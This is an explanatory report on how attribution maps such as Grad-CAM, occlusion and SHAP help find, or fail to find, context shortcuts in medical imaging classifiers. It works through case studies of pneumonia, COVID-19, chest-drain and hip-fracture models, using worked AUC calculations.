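# Using attribution maps to find context shortcuts in medical and driving vision systems

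## What context shortcuts and attribution maps are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "pedestrian". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to label pictures from examples rather than from rules written by people. Developers collect thousands of correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs agree with the labels. Hospitals use image classifiers to help read X-rays, and cars use them to detect people and obstacles in camera images.

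Developers who build a program this way have no description of the rule it follows, and the rule sometimes depends on the wrong part of the picture. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the model should recognise. A context shortcut lies in the surroundings of the object or lesion, or in how and where somebody took the picture, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, ink on the skin beside a mole, or the street around a pedestrian. Researchers often propose attribution maps as the way to catch such cues. An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap, scores each region of an input by its influence on the model's output, usually as colours laid over the image. If the colours fall on the marker and not on the lung, something is probably wrong with the model.

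### Why training produces shortcuts and ordinary tests miss them

Cows mostly appear on grass in photographs, so a network can find cows by detecting grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Suppose that 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass and 95% of the photographs of other animals do not. A program that detects only grass would label 95% of the collection correctly. Training measures only how far the network's answers are from the labels, not how the network reached them.

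Grass is also easier to learn than the outline of a cow, because it can be recognised by colour and fine texture, while the outline changes with pose and distance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation procedure favours simple functions. Adding more images doesn't help much if the additional cows are also standing on grass.

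A network learns to rely more heavily on a cue the more closely that cue follows the label. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added faint noise to chest X-rays so that it correlated with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They then measured the gap between the share of collapsed lungs the network detected in images with the noise and the share it detected in images without it. The gap was 1.0 when the noise followed the label perfectly, meaning the network found every case with noise and none without. It was 0.94 when the noise agreed with the label 95% of the time and 0.45 at 75%, compared with 0.13 for a network trained on clean images.

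Developers normally test a network on images held back from training. They split the collection at random, so the held-back images have the same proportion of cows on grass, and the grass detector scores 95% on them too. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind but no better than random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which of these is the intended rule "is clearly in the eye of the beholder", and a test on images of the same kind cannot show which one the network learned.

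Medical studies usually report test results as an AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that relies on the hospital's marker can have an excellent AUC as long as the marker is also correlated with the disease in the test images.

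One way to look for shortcuts is an external test, which uses data from hospitals, places or devices that supplied no training data. Boland and colleagues, for instance, trained their pneumothorax models on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another institution's. But an external test exposes a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the label is weaker or absent in the new data. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, and the popular X-ray collections often contain images taken after treatment, so a network can learn to detect the drain. Doctors elsewhere use the same drains, so a drain detector might do respectably at a second hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A poor external result is ambiguous too, because the new hospital may simply have different patients or a different make of scanner.

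### Kinds of cue, and context that helps

A cue can be localised in one part of the image, like a metal marker, a chest drain or a heart monitor cable, or diffuse across the whole image, like a scanner's contrast, its characteristic noise or the overall brightness. The distinction matters because attribution maps assign influence to places in the image, and a diffuse cue has no particular place.

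Diffuse and localized cues also affect a network at different depths. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of their networks to measure how confident each layer was about the answer. When the cue was noise, the network was far too confident in its earliest layers, whereas most of the excess confidence from a small square appeared only in the later ones. They suspect that a network can use noise after very little processing, which would make diffuse cues the easier shortcut.

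Shrinking an image can strengthen shortcuts. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines the slowest variations across an image, roughly its overall brightness and colour. On GTOS, a collection of photographs of ground surfaces, the very lowest-frequency components accounted for 28% of accuracy at 224×224 pixels, 41% at 112×112 and 47% at 56×56. On a collection of colorectal images, the share rose from 24% to 35%. Shrinking a 2,000-pixel X-ray to the 224 pixels that many networks accept is the same kind of reduction.

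Using context is not always a fault. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, though people's judgement suffers much less than a network's when the surroundings are missing. A driver who sees a bus stop is right to expect pedestrians. The use of context is harder to judge when the context carries real information about something other than the question. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a medical review, mentions models for COVID-19 that used the "portable" marker on chest X-rays. Staff take portable X-rays at the bedside, generally of sicker patients, so the marker is informative for predicting who will deteriorate. But when the task is to tell whether the lungs show COVID-19, the marker only reflects the staff's earlier decision to X-ray the patient at the bedside, and it becomes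 useless in a hospital that X-rays everyone there.

Müller and Berens (2026) describe this in causal terms in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. A confounder is a factor outside the image that affects both the disease label and a second attribute, and the image contains traces of both. For example, a hospital with many severe cases may also have its own scanner and markers. One pneumonia model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token in the image. In such data, the marker predicts the disease without any causal connection between them, and the prediction fails when the confounder changes. Whether context misleads a model therefore depends on the task and on where the model is used, and can't be determined from the pixels alone.

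### How programs compute the maps

The gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is the oldest kind of attribution map and takes the least computation. The network first computes its score for a class, such as "pneumonia". A single backward pass, the same computation used in training, then gives the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter or darker. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative at the pixel's position. In a colour image, it shows the largest of the three channels' absolute values.

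The justification is that a linear formula, with the derivatives as its coefficients, approximates the network near one image, but only for small changes. If a marker has already pushed the score onto a plateau, making the marker slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though deleting the marker would change the answer. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, warns about this.

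Class activation maps are coarser. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records where a certain pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used networks that compute a class score by summing each channel in the last convolutional layer over the grid, multiplying each total by a learned weight for the class, and adding the results. The map comes from applying the weights before summing over the grid. Adding the weighted channels together at each cell gives one number per cell, and these numbers sum to the class score.

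That trick requires a network with exactly this ending. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extends it to other convolutional networks by taking the weights from gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ )

Here y is the score for the class, Aᵏ is channel k, Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The first line averages the gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel. The second line multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU because regions with a negative influence probably belong to other classes, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

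An imaginary pneumonia model with two channels on a 2×2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. One channel responds to a metal marker in the upper left corner of the X-ray, and the other responds to lung tissue.

| Cell | Marker channel | Gradient for marker channel | Lung channel | Gradient for lung channel | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
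| Upper right | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The marker channel's gradients average (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5, and the lung channel's average (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.1. The upper left cell therefore gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.0, and the lower right cell gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The map is bright in the corner and nearly dark over the lungs, as it should be for a model that depends mostly on the marker.

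The same example shows what information the procedure discards. In the lower right cell, the lung channel has a gradient of zero, so a small change there would not affect the score. The cell still receives 0.3 because averaging discards the location of each gradient. Suppose instead that the lung channel's average were −0.1, so that lung tissue counted against pneumonia. The three lung cells would come out at −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and ReLU would set them all to zero. A viewer would see the marker but no sign of the lungs' negative contribution. Finally, software usually rescales each map to its own maximum, so a map with values a hundred times smaller would look identical.

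Grad-CAM's grid also limits how precisely it can locate image features. In several common networks, the last grid has 7×7 cells for an image of 224×224 pixels, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring cells, which makes the map smoother but adds no information. If a marker ten pixels wide and the tip of a collarbone lie in the same cell, the map cannot separate them. On an original X-ray of 2,000×2,000 pixels, each cell covers about 286×286 pixels.

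Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a network with a 7×7 grid, with a version they had altered to have a 14×14 grid. The original classified images better, but even with five guesses it failed to locate the object in 49% of cases, compared with 43% for the altered version, which they attributed to the original's coarser grid. In radiology, a team that compared maps with radiologists similarly suspected that stretching 14×14 maps to fit X-rays of about 2,000×2,000 pixels contributed to the maps' poor performance, according to the technology site The Decoder. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* also notes that Grad-CAM can struggle with small features, and most markers are small.

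Occlusion doesn't use gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network locates an object or just uses the surrounding context. They slid a grey square across an image, ran the network at each position and recorded the score for the correct class. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian but left a ball visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the car, but the score was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response in a channel is evidently not the same as influence on the answer, which is why Grad-CAM needs to weight its channels. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from three such images that the network was locating the objects, though elsewhere in the paper they show a channel that responds to grass in the background.

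Occlusion measures an actual change in the output, but it is slow. The tutorial's version moves an 8-pixel square in steps of 4 pixels across a 64-pixel image, so one map takes 15 × 15 = 225 runs. Occlusion can also miss a cue that has a substitute. If a marker and a chest drain are each enough for a high score, covering only one of them changes little. It can also miss a diffuse cue, because the square never covers all of it at once.

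*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. SHAP adds regions of the image one at a time, records how much each addition changes the score, and averages each region's change over all possible orders. These averages and a base value sum to the score. Because twenty regions already allow about a million combinations, programs estimate the values from a sample.

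These methods can disagree with one another. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a weak rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions and 0 no relation. The older methods they tried had lower correlations with occlusion.

### What a map leaves open

An attribution map shows only which region of an image mattered to a network, so the viewer has to guess which property of that region mattered. If an accurate map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to the cloudy patches of pneumonia or to the grain of a particular scanner, which appears throughout the image, and the map would look the same either way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a photograph that a network could label as a dog or as a musical instrument, where the map doesn't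 explain the reason for either label. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, adds that maps rarely distinguish what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it, and that clinicians may mistake a map for insight into a mechanism because it matches clinical intuition. The tutorial therefore distinguishes a map's plausibility (whether it looks reasonable to a person) from its faithfulness (whether it changes when the model does). Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a shortcut in the training images.

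A map also doesn't show whether the model was wrong to use the region. Using the "portable" marker is a defect in a model that is meant to diagnose COVID-19 and perhaps acceptable in one that forecasts deterioration, but the two models' maps could be identical. Somebody who knows the task has to make that judgement.

Much therefore depends on what the viewer knows beforehand. A viewer can use a map to confirm a shortcut that somebody already suspects or to discover one that nobody has named. Confirming is fairly well defined. If dermatologists worry about ink, a program can outline the ink in every photograph and compare the average attribution inside the outline with the average on the lesion. Hinns and Martens (2025) describe a method of this sort in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* and note that it cannot find a pattern unless somebody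 has supplied the outline.

Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is much harder, partly because a small sample of maps may not include it. Hinns and Martens cite a watermark that appeared in about 20% of the horse pictures in a standard photo collection before anyone suspected it. A reviewer who opens ten maps at random has an 11% chance of seeing no watermark (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). If a cue appears in 1% of the images, a reviewer who opens a hundred maps still has a 37% chance of missing it. The reviewer must also notice that the bright spots mark the same cue, even though they may be in a different corner each time.

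Selvaraju and colleagues report a case in which the maps did help discover a shortcut. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on held-back images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a further test. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. But the low test accuracy had already given them a reason to look for a shortcut, and the cue was both localised and a familiar stereotype. A band of colour along the edge of an X-ray would be harder to interpret. Even so, clinics that use AI to read chest X-rays already use the maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach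 to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

### Research models, products on sale and vehicles on public roads

How much a shortcut matters depends on whether the system is a research model, a product on sale or part of a vehicle on public roads. Developers train and test a research model on stored images, so its output doesn't affect any patient's treatment or any vehicle's movement. A product on sale is a system that a company offers to customers, in medicine normally after a regulator has authorised it. In a vehicle on public roads, the vision software steers, brakes or warns in real traffic, whether a private customer owns the vehicle or a company runs it in a test fleet.

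In this report, "deployed" refers only to products on sale and vehicles on public roads. A driving network that researchers run on recorded video is a research model, even if its design closely resembles the software in a car. When outside researchers test a product on sale with stored images and find a shortcut, the result shows how a deployed product behaves but does not show that it harmed a patient.

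## Case studies of medical research models

Every network in this section is a research model. COVID-Net, a COVID-19 detector, comes closest to an exception because its developers offered it to hospitals, but it is still unclear what the hospitals did with it.

### Pneumonia and the hospital system

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether a network that reads chest X-rays well at one hospital also does so at another. They collected 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Pneumonia was in fact more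 common in the Mount Sinai images, most of which were portable X-rays of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also widened the gap, because the program that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the images from Indiana. That drop could have several causes, but the network also scored only 0.805 on the held-back Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the combined set because about three quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares there consist of a sick patient from one hospital and a healthy patient from the other. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank nearly all of those pairs correctly.

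After outside reviewers had read the analysis, the team added a model that ignores the picture and gives every X-ray the average pneumonia rate of its hospital. It scored 0.861. The published counts explain why. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images, a share p of 0.915, and 27,881 of the 138,648 negative images, a share n of 0.201. Suppose somebody draws one positive and one negative image at random. With probability p(1 − n), the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and the order is right. If both come from the same hospital, their scores tie and the pair counts as half. In the remaining case the order is wrong. Therefore:

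AUC = p(1 − n) + ½[pn + (1 − p)(1 − n)] = (1 + p − n)/2

AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857

The published figure is slightly higher, presumably because it covers only the held-out fifth of the images. The hospital would be useless as a cue if Mount Sinai supplied the same share of the positives as of the negatives, because p would then equal n and the formula would give an AUC of 0.5.

Zech and colleagues then drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The last column below applies the formula to each split, assuming that the test images had the same split as the training images.

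| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on held-back images from both | AUC at Indiana | AUC from the hospital alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.758 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.711 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.758 |

When the two training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on their images and on those from Indiana. The more the rates differed, in either direction, the better it scored on the training hospitals' images. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there show pneumonia and each score there could be off by about 0.09. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals did better at Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). Pooling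 the hospitals therefore did not make that network worse, but it did make the internal score a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

To learn how a network could recognise a hospital, the team trained a separate network to identify the hospital system each X-ray came from. It was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The team then computed class activation maps on a 7×7 grid for 100 NIH X-rays and counted the cells that identified the hospital on their own with at least 95% certainty. On average 35.7 of the 49 cells did, and no image had fewer than 21. The cues to the hospital were therefore mostly spread across the image. The maps also showed a localised cue, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but it stood out only after the team subtracted the average from each map to highlight the strongest cells.

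These maps come from the network that identifies hospitals, so they show what information an X-ray contains. The evidence that the pneumonia network used that information comes from the AUCs. A cell in the last layer of a deep network draws on an area much wider than its own square, so some of the 35.7 cells may have responded to the token even though it was outside their squares.

The maps did not reveal one further cue, the hospital department. A network correctly separated all 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned how the images differed only by looking through them. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air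 looked white. By the formula above, knowing the department would give an AUC of only about 0.51 for predicting pneumonia, because so few of the images came from the emergency department. An accuracy figure would not have revealed such a cue, though it could matter a great deal at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

Zech and colleagues found the shortcuts in networks they had trained themselves and published the findings in November 2018. No patient had depended on the networks' output. An external test and a model given no images revealed the hospital effect, attribution maps highlighted the token, and manual review found the inverted images.

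### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In 2020, developers who were short of COVID-19 X-rays put together training sets from whatever images were public. Often all the positives came from one collection and all the negatives from another. In the formula above, p is then 1 and n is 0, so a model that recognises only the collection has a perfect AUC of 1.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They posted a preprint in autumn 2020, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021. All three worked at the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School, which reported (2021) that they were already suspicious of the models because of how developers had assembled the data. DeGrave and Janizek explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models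 that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that most developers had published instructions rather than finished networks, so the team built a representative network, varied it and audited hundreds of models.

They began with an external test. They built their first training set in the usual way, with positive images from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from the figures of scientific papers, and negative images from the 112,120 NIH X-rays. In the preprint, the AUC was 0.992 on held-back images and 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They expected fewer problems with a second training set, because its positive and negative images both came from Valencia, but the network trained on it scored 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first set. The team describes the first drop as a loss of half the performance, meaning that the margin above chance (an AUC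 of 0.5) fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School's news page reported this as a halving of accuracy, which would be a far worse result.

A drop in performance can also come from a change in what the labels mean. Images chosen for a scientific paper probably show obvious disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. The team therefore counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they replaced the network with simpler models.

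The researchers then computed attribution maps using Expected Gradients, which blends each X-ray step by step with a set of comparison images and adds up the gradients along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19, including the corners of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, arrows drawn on published figures, and the left-right markers, whose style differed between the collections.

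The third step used generated images. The team trained networks to redraw negative X-rays until another network could not tell them from positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, a real sign of the disease, but often also had different markers and differently shaded borders. The images showed how the two collections differed but not whether a particular classifier used those differences, so the researchers gave them to the classifiers they were auditing, which generally switched to the opposite answer. The redrawn X-rays served as counterfactual images, but because the lungs, markers and borders all changed at once, they could not show how much each one mattered.

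Finally, the team swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray by hand to isolate the marker's effect. They report the network's output as log-odds, so an output of x means odds of eˣ to 1, or a probability of eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The table adds these probabilities and the result of another edit, in which the team moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images.

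| Edit | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

In the positive image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, a factor of roughly 280. The predicted probability was still 98.8%, so the label did not change, and a doctor who saw only the label would not have noticed the drop. The probability may have stayed that high because of diseased lungs or other shortcuts, and the swap can't separate the two. The effect on the negative image was much more serious. A marker alone raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50%,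 just below the point where the label changes. A screening program that raised an alert at 40% would have flagged this patient.

As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did. The reported p-value for the negative image implies that four of the 1,000 patches raised its output more than the marker did. The test used only one positive and one negative image, chosen to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often a marker decides a case.

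DeGrave and colleagues had not developed the published models they examined. They suspected a shortcut because of where the data came from, and an external test confirmed a problem. They then used attribution maps and synthetic images to find which cues were involved, and edited images to show the marker's influence. Their work was public by October 2020, about half a year after the first COVID-19 detectors appeared.

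### COVID-Net, its developers' audit and its use in hospitals

COVID-Net was one of the first systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) developed it at the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI. They trained it on 13,975 X-rays from five public collections; only 358 of the X-rays showed COVID-19. It classified 93.3% of its test images correctly. To guard against shortcuts, the developers cropped the top 8% of every image to remove text and audited the network with GSInquire, an explanation method that marks the regions critical to a decision. In several example X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the marked regions lay mostly in the lungs. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network was not relying on improper information such as embedded symbols or imaging artefacts.

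In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained COVID-Net and two similar networks on the same combined collection, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds. COVID-Net's accuracy fell from 86% to 44%, while a program that always answered "COVID-19" would have been correct on 45% of the test images. A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps found that they commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue rather than the cloudy patches typical of the infection.

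Researchers found several faults only by looking at the data directly. Harkness and colleagues inspected one source of COVID-19 images by eye and found disk-shaped markers throughout. Nearly all the X-rays of children were in the class for other kinds of pneumonia, so a network could rule out COVID-19 by recognising a child. According to the original labels, only 264 of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images from the largest source had a diagnosis of pneumonia.

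Two reviews of attribution maps reached opposite conclusions about networks trained on nearly the same images. The reviews used different methods and separately trained networks, but the number of images reviewed probably mattered too. Janizek told the Allen School that an AI system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

Even a large set of attribution maps may point to the wrong cue. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) tested COVID-Net and four general-purpose networks. The researchers trained the four on positive images from COVID-Net's collection and negative ones from Valencia. On test images with the same origins, the networks detected 84% to 94% of the COVID-19 cases. When the researchers reversed the origins, the networks detected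 only 4% to 8%, far below chance, because they had learned to recognise the source of the images.

The maps often highlighted regions outside the lungs, including places where text or symbols can appear, which suggested a localised cue. Dhont and colleagues tested this by setting every pixel outside the lungs to zero and retraining the four general-purpose networks on the blanked images from COVID-Net's collection. Performance did not change. They concluded that the bias came from overall differences in contrast or noise, which remained after they tried to standardise the brightness of all the images. Their experiment does not prove that the original networks ignored the markers, since a network that loses one shortcut can learn another when retrained. But anyone who had trusted the maps and cropped out the markers would still have had an equally unreliable model.

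COVID-Net's developers released it publicly in March 2020 and called it "by no means a production-ready solution". DarwinAI and the software company Red Hat later announced a joint effort to bring it to hospitals through a web interface, citing support and contributions from around 20 clinical institutes and healthcare providers. The Allen School reports evidence that multiple hospitals deployed COVID-Net, but could not tell whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or non-existent, because doctors normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals are wary of liability. This report treats COVID-Net as a research model because none of this evidence establishes that it affected a patient's treatment.

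The model's developers looked for shortcuts in 2020 with an explanation method and found none. Outside researchers found the problem in 2021 and 2022 by testing on data from other hospitals and inspecting the training images. This work came after the release and the announcement of the hospital project, though no source reports any harm.

### External tests, explanations and chest drains

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that an external test is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease, and that explanation methods should be required before clinical use. Both conclusions apply beyond COVID-19.

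One study trained networks to recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and whether the beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back. These networks kept AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on a dataset they had not seen. If men catch COVID-19 more often than women both where a model was trained and at a new hospital, the model can use sex as a shortcut and still do well on an external test.

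The second conclusion, which requires explanations, is both too strict and too weak. In the researchers' own audit, an external test gave the first sign of trouble and an edited image gave the most direct proof. The maps helped the researchers decide what to edit, but other methods, including manual review, can also guide that choice. COVID-Net would have met the requirement, since its developers had already obtained explanations and found them reassuring. A stricter condition would be to show, by changing or balancing the suspected cues, that the output does not depend on them.

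The chest drain is the clearest practical example of a shortcut that external testing can miss, because hospitals everywhere use drains. Like the ink that dermatologists draw around a suspicious mole, a drain reflects a doctor's earlier judgement. Zech and colleagues warned that a network relying on drains might fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung arrive without one.

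*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) measured the effect of drains by scoring images with and without them separately. A network trained on 24,000 X-rays had an AUC of 0.85 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The paper cites an earlier result on the NIH images with a wider gap, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, and an overall AUC of 0.87. Such a gap could also arise without a shortcut, because doctors may put drains into the larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* sorted collapsed lungs by size and found that CheXNet, the network whose design Zech and colleagues had reproduced, did poorly on those without a drain in every size group. CheXNet's performance rose notably with the share of cases that had a drain.

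Drains can also create an apparent difference between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used slice discovery, in which a program groups images that a network handles badly so that a researcher can look for what they have in common. These groups had an unusual share of drains. The researchers then compared the network's AUC for men and women and found a significant difference (p < 0.001), which was no longer significant once both sexes had the same share of drains (p > 0.1). This comes close to using a tool to discover a shortcut, though the tool was a program that groups errors, not an attribution map, and the researchers already knew from earlier work that drains were a likely cause.

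Checking for drains requires knowing which images contain one, but most public collections lack that label, so researchers now use a second network to add it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card and found every drain in its test images, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) was weaker, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so the researchers discarded every image for which its prediction was uncertain. Confirming a cue therefore takes little compute once someone has identified it, but the result depends on the accuracy of the labels.

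Newer networks may depend on drains less. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) tests small classifiers built on MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images and text. On the NIH images, it reports AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The studies use different networks and test images, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to pre-training alone.

Zech and colleagues wrote in 2018 that others had already noticed the drains in the NIH images. The suspicion came from knowing that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, and by 2022 separate scores for images with and without drains had confirmed it. All the networks were research models.

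### Hip fractures and hospital procedure

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied cues that are not objects in the image in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. The record for each X-ray contained the fracture label, five patient traits, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 hospital process variables. The process variables describe how the hospital handled the case, including the department, the scanner, the priority of the order and the time the patient waited.

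Networks predicted each of these variables from the X-ray better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Their AUC for fracture was 0.78. A model given only the process variables and no image predicted fracture better, with an AUC of 0.89.

The team then tested whether the image network was detecting broken bones or the circumstances in which patients with broken bones have X-rays. They used case-control matching, a method from epidemiology. For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, a program selected the non-fracture image with the most similar records. If the network recognises fractures, it should still be able to tell the two apart.

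| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex, as nearly as possible | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital process variables | 0.52 |

Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, hardly changed the result, but when all the variables were matched, the network did no better than chance. One likely source of the shortcut is the emergency department. Patients who have fallen are more likely to have a fracture, and the hospital sends them to particular departments, whose scanners leave recognisable traces in the image. Consistent with this, matching on symptoms also made fracture rates more similar on the two most-used scanners.

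An attribution map would help little here. At best, it could highlight the pixels the network used to recognise a scanner. No region of an X-ray corresponds to an urgent order or a long wait, so a viewer would have to guess the connection from knowing how the hospital works.

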